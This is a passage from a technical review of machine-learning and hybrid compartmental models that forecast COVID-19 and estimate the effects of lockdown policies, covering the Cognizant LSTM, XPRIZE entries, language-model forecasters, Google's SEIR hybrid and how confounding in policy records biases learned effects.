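The other piece of epidemiology in the predictor is the fraction of the population that can still catch the disease, calculated as (P − Y)/P, where P is the population and Y is the total of recorded cases so far. Miikkulainen and colleagues divide each observed ratio by this fraction before training and multiply each prediction by it afterwards. This assumes that infection gives full and lasting immunity and that every infection has been recorded.

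In a country of 60 million with 250,000 recorded cases, the factor is 59.75/60, or 0.996. If the true number of infections was ten times higher, which was plausible in the spring of 2020, the factor should be 57.5/60, or 0.958. This difference has little effect on a two-week forecast, because the program divides by the factor in training and multiplies by nearly the same number when it forecasts.

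Counting only recorded cases when adjusting for immunity matters a great deal over months. Suppose a country has no restrictions and the network keeps predicting a daily growth ratio of 1.1, which is multiplied by the share of the population not yet recorded as infected. Cases stop growing when that share falls to 1/1.1, which happens when recorded cases reach 9% of the population. If one infection in ten is recorded, 91% of people have been infected by then. An SIR epidemic with the same initial growth and a ten-day infectious period has an R₀ of 2, and infections start to fall when half the population has been infected.

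The form of the factor adds an error in the opposite direction. Lozano, Garibo-i-Orts and colleagues, in *Open Data Science to Fight COVID-19*, show from the SIR equations that the ratio the network has to predict equals β + (1 − γ) × P/S, where S is the number of people still susceptible. In the example, this ratio rises from 1.1 at the start of the epidemic to 2.0 when half the population is susceptible. A network that keeps predicting 1.1 therefore makes the forecast curve bend too early if all infections are recorded, and too late if only one in ten is. The network could not learn the right behaviour from the first months of the pandemic, because no country had recorded anything like half its population as cases.

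Miikkulainen and colleagues call such models data-driven, and theirs learns the size and timing of policy effects from data. They built in the rest of its structure: cases multiply from one day to the next, recorded infections reduce the susceptible population, and restrictions can only slow the spread.

### Six months, one day at a time

The network learns to predict one day ahead. To forecast further, the program converts the predicted ratio into a number of cases, adds the ratio to the case history and the next day's policy levels to the policy history, drops the oldest day from each, and runs the network again. This procedure, called an autoregressive rollout, needs a schedule of future policies, so a user can estimate the effect of a different policy by changing the schedule. Miikkulainen and colleagues ran it for up to 180 days, with uncertainty ranges from a separate statistical model.

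The conversion into cases reproduces a weekend dip by itself, although Miikkulainen and colleagues credit the model with discovering that France and Spain report far fewer cases at weekends. Suppose that cases averaged 1,000 a day over the past week and that last Sunday's count was 700. If the network and the susceptible factor together give a ratio of 0.98, the new seven-day average is 980. The seven-day total must then fall by 140, so the forecast for this Sunday is 700 − 140 = 560. With a ratio of exactly 1, the forecast repeats last Sunday's count.

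From the 22nd day of a rollout, every growth ratio in the input is one of the network's own predictions, and the only new information is the policy schedule. While preparing their entry to the XPRIZE challenge, Lozano and colleagues found that any fixed combination of policies therefore led to the same predicted growth ratio in every country and region, and in any period, once it had been in force for about 21 days. They named this the Rₙ synchronization principle and based part of their search for good policies on it.

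They found the principle by experiment, and it is unsurprising given the predictor's design. Once the real history has left the window, the output settles at a value that, when fed back in, gives the same value again. If there is only one such value, it depends only on the policies. Until the susceptible factor begins to matter, a long forecast for a country is then little more than its current case count multiplied repeatedly by a number that is the same for every country with those policies. If that number is 1.02, the forecast has daily cases growing about 35-fold in 180 days, but if the country's true ratio under the same policies is 1.01, they grow only sixfold.

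One of the paper's examples shows how treating countries alike can lead to errors. Starting from 16 March 2020, the model predicted far fewer cases in Italy, which was under lockdown, than the country went on to have. The network had learned from 20 countries and a later period. Miikkulainen and colleagues suggest that Italians may have followed the rules less strictly at that stage, or that the population was older and more susceptible than elsewhere. They conclude that models might have to take local factors into account.

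The paper also plots 180-day forecasts for four countries, made after training on data up to 17 April 2020. With the strict policies then in force, forecast cases fell to zero. With no restrictions, they rose steeply and eventually declined as the population became immune. The paper presents these trajectories as meaningful, and their general shapes are right, but many different sets of weights would produce much the same shapes. A constant ratio below 1 always takes cases to zero, and a constant ratio above 1 always produces a rise that the susceptible factor eventually reverses. Only the first 14 days could be compared with real data, and they matched well.

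### The test of May 2020

For a more systematic test, Miikkulainen and colleagues trained the network on data up to 6 May 2020 and forecast the next 14 days for the 20 countries with the most cases. They compared it with four standard methods: linear regression, a random forest (an average over many decision trees), support vector regression, and a plain neural network without memory. Like the network, these methods predicted the growth ratio, which was converted into cases with the same formula.

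Their main measure is the normalised case error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual number of cases over the whole fortnight, divided by the actual number and averaged over the countries. They also ranked the five methods in each country, from 0 for the best to 4 for the worst, and measured the error in the growth ratio one day ahead.

| Method | Normalised case error, 14 days | Mean rank | Error in growth ratio, one day ahead |
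|---|---|---|---|
| Cognizant LSTM | 0.42 | 1.46 | 0.510 |
| Linear regression | 0.64 | 1.63 | 0.902 |
| Support vector regression | 0.71 | 1.76 | 0.520 |
| Random forest | 0.95 | 1.98 | 0.512 |
| Plain neural network | 2.47 | 3.19 | 0.769 |

The LSTM and the random forest are about equally accurate one day ahead. Over 14 days, the random forest's error is more than twice the LSTM's, and linear regression, the least accurate method one day ahead, comes second to the LSTM. A method can evidently do well on the quantity it was trained to predict and still go wrong when its predictions are fed back in as inputs. The LSTM's built-in constraints probably help here by keeping the effect of policies within bounds, but the test cannot confirm this because the paper does not include an LSTM without them.

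The one-day errors are also suspiciously large for a quantity that is usually close to 1. In a separate experiment, Miikkulainen and colleagues removed days with a ratio above 2 and kept only the 17 countries that the model predicted best, and the error fell to about 0.03. A few days of erratic reporting, which no method could have predicted, probably account for most of the 0.51. Even an error of 0.03 would put a rollout off by about half after 14 days if it always had the same sign.

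An average error of 42% in a two-week total is also large in absolute terms. The LSTM's mean rank of 1.46 means that one or two of the four simpler methods did better in a typical country, while a random ordering would give a mean rank of 2. Its error in the raw number of cases was 12% smaller than that of linear regression, a gap of about one and a half standard errors. Those standard errors come from training the network ten times with different random starts, so they don't measure how the result would vary from one two-week period to another, and the test covers only one such period.

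The competitors were also weak. Miikkulainen and colleagues ran them with a software library's default settings and did not include a compartmental model or the simple rule that the next two weeks will resemble the last two. The network beat untuned general-purpose methods at a forecasting task its designers had adapted it for, but this does not show that a learned model forecasts better than an epidemiological one, which was the comparison the paper's opening argument called for.

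Like any forecast score, the result covers only policies that were in force, and by May 2020 few countries had lifted most of their restrictions after a first peak. Miikkulainen and colleagues advise treating the model's suggestions for that stage as indicative only.

### Rivals and successors

The organisers of the XPRIZE challenge gave competitors the Cognizant predictor as a baseline, and Lozano and colleagues, from Valencia, won with a predictor that improved on it. Their predictor keeps the formula (1 − g) × h and the correction for susceptible people, but uses a more elaborate model for h. The team grouped countries and regions by the shape of their case curves and used a general network for 135 of them and eight specialised networks for the rest. The choice of network therefore adds information about a region beyond its latest three weeks of data. The policy inputs are the same eight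 NPIs.

Lozano and colleagues trained on data from the 20 most affected countries up to 17 December 2020 and tested on 236 countries and regions. The average error was 126 cases per 100,000 people over three weeks, compared with 158 for the baseline, and 804 over 180 days, compared with 935. Without the specialised networks, the three-week error was 138, but the mean rank was no better than the baseline's, which suggests that the larger h helped a lot in some regions but not in most. Lozano and colleagues say that stricter policies give a larger g, but they describe no constraint on the weights that would guarantee this. The president of the Valencian government received the forecasts during the wave that followed Christmas 2020. The team describes them as very accurate but gives no figures for the region.

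A later predictor for the 50 US states uses gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Its developers required the weights in both branches to be zero or positive, so that stricter policies would always lower predicted growth and faster past growth would always raise it. Non-negative weights guarantee this in the Cognizant LSTM but not in a GRU. A GRU blends its old memory with a newly computed value. A higher input gives the new value more weight, so the output can fall if the new value is smaller than the old memory. The developers then added a third branch for day-to-day changes in policy, whose output is added to (1 − g) × h. They reasoned that when restrictions have been loosened for several days, infections are probably falling, since governments no longer need the measures. Using this association may improve a forecast, but it is the same one that caused model A's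 error in the hypothetical comparison at the start. The developers state no constraint on the new branch, so a stricter policy can raise predicted growth through it as well.

In tests on the eight months from August 2020 to March 2021, this model's error was about 20% of actual cases for six-day forecasts and 33% for thirty-day forecasts. At thirty days, its absolute error was about a fifth smaller than those of two other neural models and two linear ones. The other neural models also had the third branch, so the comparison does not isolate that branch's contribution. It again included no compartmental models. Some forecasts were much worse than the averages. For example, the model predicted that cases in Iowa would fall in November 2020, but they rose dramatically.

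A network need not treat policies separately. *Predicting infections in the Covid-19 pandemic* (Zehtabian, Khodadadeh and colleagues, 2021) describes an LSTM that receives recent growth and 12 policy levels together and has to learn how they combine. The researchers had to clip its output to a range from 0 to 2 so that long forecasts would not diverge. Clipping is a cruder safeguard than the Cognizant design, since it prevents absurd growth but still allows predictions that lockdowns spread the disease. *PAN-cODE* instead learns a differential equation for a hidden state of the epidemic, which depends on how strict the restrictions are.

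Zehtabian and colleagues ranked fifth of 336 teams on the XPRIZE leaderboard in January 2021. Eleven months later, they tried to improve the competition's models, including the Cognizant predictor, using data on national culture, compartmental equations and newer network designs. These additions could improve short-term forecasts, but accuracy over several months was "still very low". The second-placed team in the challenge, from Ljubljana, had also combined machine learning with an SEIR model, according to XPRIZE's *Pandemic Response Challenge*.

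The Cognizant predictor's developers retrained it almost daily as new records arrived. According to the project's page, *AI-based Intervention Recommendations for COVID-19*, they originally trained it on growth ratios under a population constraint because data were limited. From 10 October 2021, with far more data available, they trained it to predict cases per 100,000 people instead. They had used the earlier epidemiological structure partly as a substitute for data, and relaxed it once they had enough.

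### Policies as text

The forecasters described so far receive a policy as a handful of ordinal codes, which cannot represent how a rule was worded or whom it exempted. PandemicLLM, published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2025, instead gives text to a large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of writing to predict the next word. According to the survey *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025), each structured prompt combines a US state's spatial and demographic characteristics, its recent epidemic figures, descriptions of its public health policies, and reports from genomic surveillance, which tracks the variants in circulation. The model then assigns the state's future hospitalisation trend to one of several ordered classes.

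Text input makes it easier to add new kinds of information. A report that a more contagious variant has appeared can go into the prompt as a sentence, whereas a variant affects the Cognizant predictor's forecasts only after it has changed the case counts. The text-based approach also needs more data. *EpiLLM* (2025), which presents another language-model forecaster, credits PandemicLLM with first treating epidemic forecasting as a reasoning problem, but notes that such detailed data are often scarce or confidential.

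Memon and colleagues built CovidLLM in 2026 to compare policies. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model with seven billion weights, on weekly data from the 50 US states between January 2021 and late 2022. The prompt contains hospital admissions, cases, vaccination rates, fixed characteristics of the state and a proposed policy, and a small GRU network adds a summary of the preceding weeks. The model predicts next week's hospitalisation trend as one of five classes. To look further ahead, they ran it in a loop for six weeks from 5 September 2022, with a second language model proposing the policies.

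CovidLLM reads a text prompt, but the prompt describes policy only as 13 levels from the Oxford tracker, each on a scale from 0 to 4, without the extra detail that text could carry. It covers more measures than the Cognizant predictor did, but just as coarsely. The output is also a coarse class, which gives the direction and rough size of a change. That may be enough to warn hospitals, but it doesn't show how many admissions a restriction would prevent.

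A language model also has no equivalent of the Cognizant constraint. The LSTM's designers could keep the weights that process policies separate and hold them above zero, but a fine-tuned language model processes the whole prompt with the same weights. Confounding in the records can therefore pass into its predictions, and entering a stricter policy may produce a forecast of a worse outbreak.

Meta released LLaMA-2 in July 2023, after the period that CovidLLM forecasts, so LLaMA-2's original training text may include accounts of how the pandemic went in those months. A good score on 2022 data could then partly reflect that text. The small LSTM of 2020 did not have this problem, because its designers trained it from random weights on records that ended the day before the test began.

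## Interpretability, and hybrids that put a neural network inside a compartmental model

A health official who doubts a model's recommendation will want to find the assumption behind it and check that assumption against other evidence. Whether they can do this depends largely on where the model represents the effect of a policy.

### What an official can look up

The quantities that drive a compartmental model have names and units, so researchers can check them against other evidence. They can test patients repeatedly to see whether an average infectious period of five days is about right, and compare an assumed 60% cut in transmission with surveys that ask people how many others they met each day. *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics* (Eshtewy, Forootani and Ahangari Sisi, 2026) lists interpretability among the reasons epidemiologists use such models so widely.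 *Artificial intelligence for modelling infectious disease epidemics* (Kraemer, Tsui and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanistic models, which include compartmental models, as "explainable by construction". An interpretable estimate can still be wrong, but critics could dispute the 81% reduction that Flaxman and colleagues attributed to lockdown because it was explicit.

Given a policy history, the Cognizant LSTM outputs a single number, g, which does not divide into separate effects for schools, workplaces and so on. A user can raise one measure at a time and see how g changes, but the change depends on the other measures and on their timing within the 21-day window.

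The value of g is also hard to compare with anything measured outside the model. In the earlier example, h was 1.25 and g was 0.22. In the SIR equations, taken in daily steps, that g corresponds to a 61% cut in the contact rate if people are infectious for five days and a 79% cut if they are infectious for ten. If h is 1.05 and the infectious period is five days, the same g corresponds to a 92% cut. A contact survey therefore cannot confirm or refute a g of 0.22.

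A network without this structure, such as Zehtabian and colleagues' LSTM or CovidLLM, has no internal number that represents a policy's effect. Users can change an input to see how the output responds, or run software that scores how much each input contributed. Kraemer and colleagues note that researchers have begun to apply such scores to infectious disease models, but nobody has published comprehensive guidelines for them. They list weak explainability first among the fundamental limits of AI in epidemic modelling, and connect it with the difficulty of generalising to situations outside the data.

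Hybrid models are meant to learn from data while keeping quantities that people can interpret. *From Mechanistic Models to AI Synergy*, an October 2026 review, distinguishes them from AI that only speeds up a mechanistic model and from networks, such as physics-informed networks, that are trained with a penalty for departing from known equations. A hybrid joins a learned part to a mechanistic part, and what a user can check depends on how the two are joined.

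### Learned rates in an SEIR model

Arık, Shor and colleagues (2021), in *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19*, describe a hybrid that Google developed with academic partners in the United States and Japan. Its core is an SEIR model with extra compartments. People who catch the virus pass through the exposed compartment and then become infectious but undocumented. Some recover without ever taking a test. Others receive a diagnosis and move to a documented compartment, from which they recover, die or enter hospital. Hospital patients can move on to intensive care and then to a ventilator. The number of new infections each day is

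(β₁ × I₁ + β₂ × I₂) × S/N

where I₁ and I₂ are the numbers of undocumented and documented infectious people, and each group has its own contact rate.

An ordinary SEIR model would keep these rates fixed or change them by hand. Google's model has learned functions, called encoders, which recalculate most of the rates for every place and day:

rate = lower bound + (upper bound − lower bound) × σ(c + b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

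The x values are inputs such as a school closure or the temperature, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The learned weights w and the constant c are the same for all places, while b differs from place to place. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. An encoder is thus about the simplest neural network possible, a single weighted sum passed through σ. Arık and colleagues chose this form so that users could see what each input contributes.

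In the US model, the inputs to the contact rates include yes-or-no variables for state orders on schools, bars and restaurants, gatherings, movement and non-essential businesses. They also include mobility measured from mobile phones, weather, test counts, past cases and deaths, and fixed characteristics such as income and population density. Google searches for symptoms are inputs to the rates of diagnosis and hospital admission. The Japanese model has only one policy input, whether a prefecture was under a state of emergency.

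A policy's weight works much like the coefficient aₖ in the transmission-rate formula, but its effect varies with β. A measure with aₖ = 0.5 always cuts β by 39%. In Google's formula, where the contact rates lie between 0 and 1 per day, a weight of −0.5 cuts β by 37% if β would otherwise be 0.1, but by only about a quarter if it would be 0.5.

The bounds are assumptions too, and an epidemiologist can find and dispute them. For example, the recovery and diagnosis rates are each capped at 0.1 per day. People therefore leave the undocumented infectious compartment at a rate of at most 0.2 per day, and stay there for at least five days on average.

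Other assumptions enter through training. Each day the program refits the weights so that the compartments match recorded cases, deaths and hospital numbers. It adds a penalty when a policy's weight is positive or a mobility weight is negative, since restrictions should lower contact and movement should raise it. This penalty discourages wrong signs but, unlike the Cognizant constraint, does not rule them out. Another penalty applies when the reproduction number rises above about 5. Without it, Arık and colleagues saw epidemiologically unreasonable peaks. Plausible reproduction numbers are therefore weak evidence that the model represents the epidemic correctly, because training penalizes implausibly high ones.

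To forecast four weeks ahead, the model also needs future values of its inputs. A separate program based on decision trees forecasts each input from its own past values. To make a counterfactual prediction, a user overrides the forecast for a policy and runs the equations again. Because the program forecasts each input separately, overriding the school input does not change the mobility forecast, although real closures keep many parents at home. The prediction therefore omits the part of a closure's effect that comes from changes in movement.

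### Eight weeks of forecasts made in advance

Google released the daily forecasts free on the web, according to Google Research's *An ML-Based Framework for COVID-19 Epidemiology*. In the eight weeks ending on 9 January 2021, the team recorded each 28-day forecast and later compared it with what happened. This is a harder test than the usual test on past data, where developers can keep adjusting a model until it fits outcomes they already know.

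| Quantity forecast, national total | Average error, USA | Average error, Japan |
|---|---|---|
| New deaths in the next 28 days | 7.1% | 28.8% |
| All deaths since the start of the pandemic | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| New cases in the next 28 days | 18.6% | 26.7% |

The figures for all deaths make the forecasts look better than they were, because most of those people had already died when the team made the forecasts. The US error of 7.1% for new deaths is also lower because overestimates in some states offset underestimates in others. The average error for individual states was 24.2%, which is more relevant to a governor. Japan had far fewer deaths for the model to learn from. More than three-quarters of its prefectures had under 30 deaths in the 28-day period, so missing by a few deaths produced a large percentage error.

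The model had a lower average error for total deaths in US states than 32 of 33 competitors in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, although the difference was statistically significant for only 13. It was the most accurate of nine models for hospital numbers, but its national error was still 59%. It did less well for cases, and simply assuming that the coming weeks would resemble the latest one was among the best ways to forecast total cases.

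Two details limit what the test can establish. Software bugs and data errors prevented 7 of the 56 daily forecasts in the USA and 12 in Japan, and the forecasts of consecutive days share 27 of their 28 days, so the study covers little more than one winter wave. The team also kept changing the model during the test. According to the supplement to the preprint, *A prospective evaluation of AI-enabled epidemiology to forecast COVID-19*, the team added weather data on 6 December, the penalty on wrong signs for US states on 23 December, and the same penalty for US counties and Japan on 8 January. Each forecast was still a genuine prediction, but the study evaluates the model together with the people who maintained it.

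### Good forecasts without the policies

Arık and colleagues also ran an ablation study, removing parts of the model one at a time to see what each contributed. Replacing the learned functions with constant rates removed the model's information about schools, mobility and weather. The learned functions had reduced the error on deaths by only 1.6%, with a spread of 2.9%, and the error on cases by 2.2%, with a spread of 3.7%. A model without policy information would therefore have forecast deaths about as well.

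A training technique mattered far more, reducing the error on deaths by 34.9%. When the program steps through past days, errors in its early predictions can grow and spoil the later ones. Google's program therefore replaces each prediction with a blend of the predicted and recorded values for most of the training, and lets the model run on its own predictions only in a final stage.

The small benefit from the learned inputs is unsurprising. Many of the people who will die in the next 28 days have already caught the virus, so a school closure that begins tomorrow cannot prevent their deaths. Therefore, if the weight on school closures were twice as large as it should be, the forecast score would probably barely change, but the estimated effect of closing schools would change a great deal. The constant-rate model could not estimate that effect.

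### School closure, snowfall and a survey's standard error

Arık and colleagues rank the inputs by their influence on the contact rate of infectious people whose cases are undocumented. In the US model, school closure came first and restrictions on bars and restaurants second. They suggest that closing schools may have reduced the spread more than other measures did.

The rest of the ranking is a reason for caution. Snowfall came third in the US model, ahead of mobility. In the Japanese model, the standard error of a survey question about symptoms came second, although it depends mainly on how many people answered and how much their answers varied, and does not itself cause infections. The state of emergency, the Japanese model's only policy input, came sixth. Among the fixed characteristics of the prefectures, the average body mass index of men came first.

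These inputs may well help a forecast, since snow falls in certain months and a survey's standard error may change as a wave builds. But this kind of ranking shows which inputs the fitted model relied on, and can't distinguish a cause from something that merely changed at the same time.

A model cannot reliably divide an effect between policies that governments introduce together, as Flaxman and colleagues found for Europe's early measures. The ranking has the same problem. If every state closed and reopened its schools and bars on the same days, weights of −0.6 for schools and 0 for bars would give the same contact rates as 0 and −0.6, or −0.3 for each. Schools would rank first in the first case, bars would rank first in the second, and the two would tie in the third. Real closures overlapped only in part, so the data narrow the range of possible weights but do not settle them.

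Arık and colleagues report that their counterfactual predictions agree with the ranking, with school closures giving the largest predicted fall in infections. This adds no evidence, because the predictions and the ranking come from the same weights. They also observe that the estimated reproduction number fell when governments imposed restrictions, but the model calculates that number from the contact rates, and training penalises any weight that would let a restriction raise them.

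### What the what-if tables contain

Readers can check the counterfactual predictions in the preprint's supplement for plausibility, which they cannot do with a ranking. The next table gives the predicted change after 28 days in the number of exposed people (those infected but not yet infectious), compared with a forecast in which policies and mobility follow their expected course.

| State | Mobility cut by 90% | All NPIs imposed at once | All NPIs imposed after 7 days |
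|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | −0.4% | −28.6% | −21.8% |
| Virginia | −0.2% | −18.3% | −12.8% |
| California | −0.1% | −12.2% | −8.2% |
| Ohio | −0.2% | −20.7% | −15.2% |
| New York | −0.1% | −6.1% | −3.7% |

Mobility was the fourth most important input in the US model, yet cutting it by 90% for four weeks lowers the model's predicted infections by only 0.4%. A real cut that large would surely lower them by more. In the fitted model, the orders account for nearly all of the reduction and the change in movement for almost none. Chin and colleagues found the opposite for Europe when they let mobility drive the model. An official who relied on Google's figures would conclude that only the order matters, not whether people comply with it.

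The dominant weight on schools also leads to odd advice. In one scenario, a state closes schools and declares an emergency but lifts its restrictions on bars, businesses, gatherings and movement. In the model, this reduces the number of exposed people by 22% in Florida and 23% in Georgia, but increases it by 19% in California.

The table also helps explain an apparent mistake in the published paper, which reports that a seven-day delay in applying all NPIs "reduced predicted cases by 45% for Japan", although its abstract describes delay as harmful. In the US table, late measures reduce infections compared with no new measures, but waiting a week leaves between 3% and 9% more people exposed than acting at once. If the Japanese figure has the same baseline, it means that measures would cut cases by 45% even if they came a week late, not that waiting is beneficial.

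Some of the hidden compartments contain numbers that are hard to believe. One table has a baseline of 7.1 million exposed people in Florida on the last day of the forecast, about a third of the state's population. The model lets at most 20% of the people in this compartment leave each day. At that maximum rate, 1.4 million Floridians would become infectious every day, and at a much slower rate people would incubate the virus for weeks or months. The same table gives 3.6 million exposed people in Texas, whereas the forecasts of 1 March 2021 start from a baseline of about 70,000 for that state. The dates or model versions may differ, but a fiftyfold gap suggests that the data hardly determine the number.

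Nobody counts exposed people, so the training data constrain their number only indirectly, and many different values can be consistent with the same deaths. In another table, 14 million of California's roughly 39.5 million people are still susceptible. If that number is too low, the model will make lifting restrictions look safer than it is, much as in the earlier example of a region where deaths could be falling because of either restrictions or immunity.

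An epidemiologist can at least notice this problem, because the model has a named susceptible compartment and antibody surveys can test whether almost two-thirds of Californians had really left it. This is an advantage over a network that maps cases to cases, even though the check counts against the model here.

Some of the academic and government organisations that answered a survey by Arık and colleagues had used the counterfactual predictions in their decisions. The team warned them that the uncertainty was high. The 95% intervals with and without a policy often overlapped, and the team advises using the forecasts only alongside other information and with the help of epidemiologists.

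### Networks on both sides of the equations

*Neural Network Augmented Compartmental Pandemic Models* (Kummer and Sidak, 2021) uses neural networks before and after a compartmental model of Austria's epidemic. The first network predicts the daily reproduction number from the Oxford tracker's policy codes and weather records from Vienna. The predicted number then drives an SEIR-type model with five-year age groups and compartments for deaths and vaccinated people.

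They had tried linear regression for the first step. It fitted past data with an R² of 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit), but when they set several NPIs to zero, it sometimes predicted a negative reproduction number, which is impossible. They found no such values with the neural network, which scored about 0.94 on data held out from training.

The compartmental model got the timing of the peaks about right, but its numbers were off "by orders of magnitude". Kummer and Sidak then trained more networks, in groups of ten, to convert its output into the recorded infections, deaths and hospital use. After this correction, the recorded infections and deaths fell within the 95% interval throughout the year from March 2020. They had fitted the pipeline to data from that same year, so the agreement does not test its forecasts.

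To estimate what each NPI had achieved, they set it to zero and ran the whole pipeline again. Without workplace closures, the simulated winter peak was slightly higher. Without compulsory masks, simulated infections and deaths nearly tripled. With no measures at all, the simulation produced up to 250,000 deaths within a year, nearly 3% of Austria's population, compared with 8,574 registered deaths by 1 March 2021. The simulated toll is so high partly because the model assumes that everyone who needs a hospital bed and cannot get one dies.

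The pipeline is harder to interpret than the SEIR equations in the middle of it, because the reported figures come from the correction networks, whose outputs need not conserve people or be consistent with any infectious period. Those networks were trained to correct errors under the policies that Austria actually had. The same corrections may not be right for an epidemic without masks, where the compartmental model's error may be quite different.

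The direction of the effects also comes partly from a rule rather than from the data. When Kummer and Sidak remove a measure, they do not let the reproduction number fall below its historical value. Like the Cognizant constraint, this prevents results in which masks spread the disease. It also hides from the user any case in which the first network had learned that they do, which would be a useful warning about the network's other estimates. In Google's model, a user who looks at the weights can at least see one with the wrong sign. Kummer and Sidak advise taking their model's predictive power "with a grain of salt".

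### Many hybrids, few operational tests

Hybrids are now common in research. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications Across Epidemiological Stages* (May 2026) included 315 studies of epidemics in human populations, of which 119 combined machine learning with mechanistic principles and 196 learned directly from data. Most were about COVID-19. In their *Nature Communications* scoping review, *Integrating artificial intelligence with mechanistic epidemiological modeling*, Ye, Pandey and colleagues (2025) see transformative potential in the combination and describe the field as advancing rapidly.

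Kraemer and colleagues are more reserved about policy questions. They judge that AI may have a limited impact on scenario modelling because mechanistic models capture the effects of interventions better, and they note that simpler AI methods have not consistently outperformed mechanistic ones. Their preference is perhaps to be expected, since the group includes Ferguson, Flaxman and Bhatt, who built some of the best-known mechanistic models of the pandemic. The group expects more from AI as a way to fit complex models quickly, which could shorten some runs from weeks to hours and let modellers explore many more scenarios before a decision.

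There is little evidence from actual use of hybrids. *Bridging Traditional Modeling and Artificial Intelligence in Measles Epidemiology*, an April 2026 review of 46 studies, describes hybrids as the most promising direction for forecasts that adapt to new data. None of those hybrids had been evaluated under operational conditions, as Google's was in its COVID-19 study. Compartmental and time-series models remained the standard for simulating policies.

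## Whether the learned effect of a policy is its causal effect

Anyone can look up the weight for school closures in Google's hybrid model, and a user of the Cognizant predictor can watch g change as a measure tightens. Both models learn the size of the effect from records of what governments did and what happened next. Miikkulainen and colleagues trusted such records to reflect the unknown influences on an epidemic, but the records also reflect why governments acted when they did, and those reasons can easily bias the learned effect of a policy.

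### Why policy records mislead

Governments tend to impose restrictions where infections are already high. *Policy Evaluation during a Pandemic* (Callaway and Li, 2021) compares US states by when they issued shelter-in-place orders. On 21 March 2020, the eight earliest states had 115 recorded cases per million people, while the ten states that issued no order that spring had 52. On 25 April the early states still had more, with 4,702 cases per million compared with 1,918.

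Many people change their behaviour without an order. In the same data, visits to shops and leisure venues on 21 March were 43% below their pre-pandemic level in the eight earliest states and 39% below it in the ten states without an order. A model that receives only a list of orders cannot represent these voluntary changes, so it may attribute them to the orders.

Governments introduce several measures at once. *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) studied 41 countries and found that those with a stay-at-home order essentially always had every other measure in the study. Most countries closed schools and universities on the same day or soon after one another, so the study could estimate only the joint effect of the two closures.

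Finally, changes in testing affect the case counts from which a model learns. Sharma and colleagues point out that, in principle, a change in testing looks different from a policy effect. If laboratories suddenly find twice as large a share of infections, recorded cases double once and then grow at the same rate as before, whereas an effective restriction lowers the growth rate, so its effect on case numbers increases every day. A gradual expansion of testing is harder to recognise. If laboratories find a 10% larger share of infections each week for two months, recorded cases grow about 10% a week faster than infections. A government that expands testing while imposing restrictions will make the restrictions look less effective than they are. If laboratories instead reach their capacity during a surge, recorded growth slows even without a restriction, and one that begins that week looks more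 effective than it is.

### A policy that works and appears to do harm

Suppose half of all periods are calm and half are surges. In calm periods no policy is in force, and cases grow at a rate of 0.1 per week, or about 10% a week. In surges they would grow at 0.5 without a policy, or about 65% a week, but the government always responds with one that cuts the rate by 0.3, so the observed rate is 0.2.

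A model whose only input is whether the policy is in force learns a growth rate of 0.2 with the policy and 0.1 without it, so it estimates that the policy raises the growth rate by 0.1. Its forecasts are still perfect, because the government keeps responding in the same way.

A second model, like the Cognizant predictor with its non-negative weights, cannot learn that a policy raises growth. It therefore cannot reproduce the pattern in the records, and its closest fit is a policy effect of zero, with growth of 0.15 in every period. The table shows each model's prediction for a surge with the policy in force and 1,000 weekly cases.

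| | Growth if the policy stays | Growth if the government lifts it | Weekly cases four weeks after lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.20 | 0.50 | 7,400 |
| Naive model | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1,500 |
| Model forbidden to learn harm | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1,800 |

A policymaker relying on either model would lift the policy. The naive model predicts fewer cases without the policy, which would be a reason to lift it even if it had no drawbacks. The constraint removes that absurd prediction, but the constrained model predicts no difference in cases, so any drawback, however small, is a reason to lift the policy.

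### Caution that coincides with a mandate

A model can also overestimate a policy's effect. Suppose a surge is growing at 0.5 when the government issues a mandate, and alarming news makes people more careful in the same week. Their caution alone would cut growth by 0.2, and the mandate cuts it by a further 0.1, so growth falls to 0.2. A model that compares the weeks before and after attributes the whole reduction of 0.3 to the mandate, three times its true effect.

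If the government then considers lifting the mandate, the model predicts that growth will return to 0.5. If people remain careful, growth will rise only to 0.3. After four weeks, 1,000 weekly cases would become 3,300 instead of the predicted 7,400, so the government may keep the mandate for longer than it would if it knew the true effect. The overestimate can also make a government complacent. In an outbreak that is growing at 0.3 among people who are already careful, the model would predict that a mandate stops growth, but cases would keep growing at 0.2.

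If a mandate makes people more cautious, that caution is part of its causal effect. Closing schools, for example, may convince parents that the danger is serious. Brauner and colleagues could not separate the effect of this signal from the effect of preventing infections in classrooms. The distinction matters when deciding whether to close schools again, since a second closure may prevent as many classroom infections as the first but is unlikely to alarm people as much.

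### When knowing recent growth repairs the bias

Unlike the naive model, most neural forecasters also receive recent case growth as an input. This can remove the bias in the example if some governments are slower to act than others.

| Situation | Growth last week | Policy this week | Growth this week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm period | 0.1 | No | 0.1 |
| Surge, government acts | 0.5 | Yes | 0.2 |
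| Surge, government waits | 0.5 | No | 0.5 |

A model that compares only periods with the same recent growth will compare the two surges and find the correct effect, −0.3. Epidemiologists call this conditioning on recent growth, and it works here because last week's growth captures everything that influenced both the government's decision and the later course of the epidemic.

If every government acts as soon as growth reaches 0.5, the last row of the table disappears, leaving no surge without the policy for comparison. The network then has to extrapolate from calm periods, and two networks that fit the records equally well may give different estimates because they were designed or trained differently. The records lack what statisticians call overlap, which requires that for every situation in which some governments acted, others in the same situation did not.

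Conditioning also fails when the governments that acted differed in some unrecorded way from those that didn't. They may have acted because hospitals were reporting more severe cases, or because the public was already frightened. If frightened people also stay at home, the surge with the policy would have slowed even without it. Conditioning on last week's growth can't correct for this, because growth was 0.5 in both places.

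The third condition concerns timing. Recent growth must come from before the policy began, since growth measured afterwards already includes the policy's effect.

The Cognizant predictor fails this condition once a policy has been in force for three weeks, as in the earlier example of two countries with flat cases, only one of them in lockdown. Only the weeks just after a policy change contain growth from before it, so they provide most of the information about the policy's effect, but they make up a small share of the training data. Callaway and Li similarly prove that adjusting for current case numbers, which the policy itself has changed, biases estimates of the policy's effect on the economy.

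### One country coded 1

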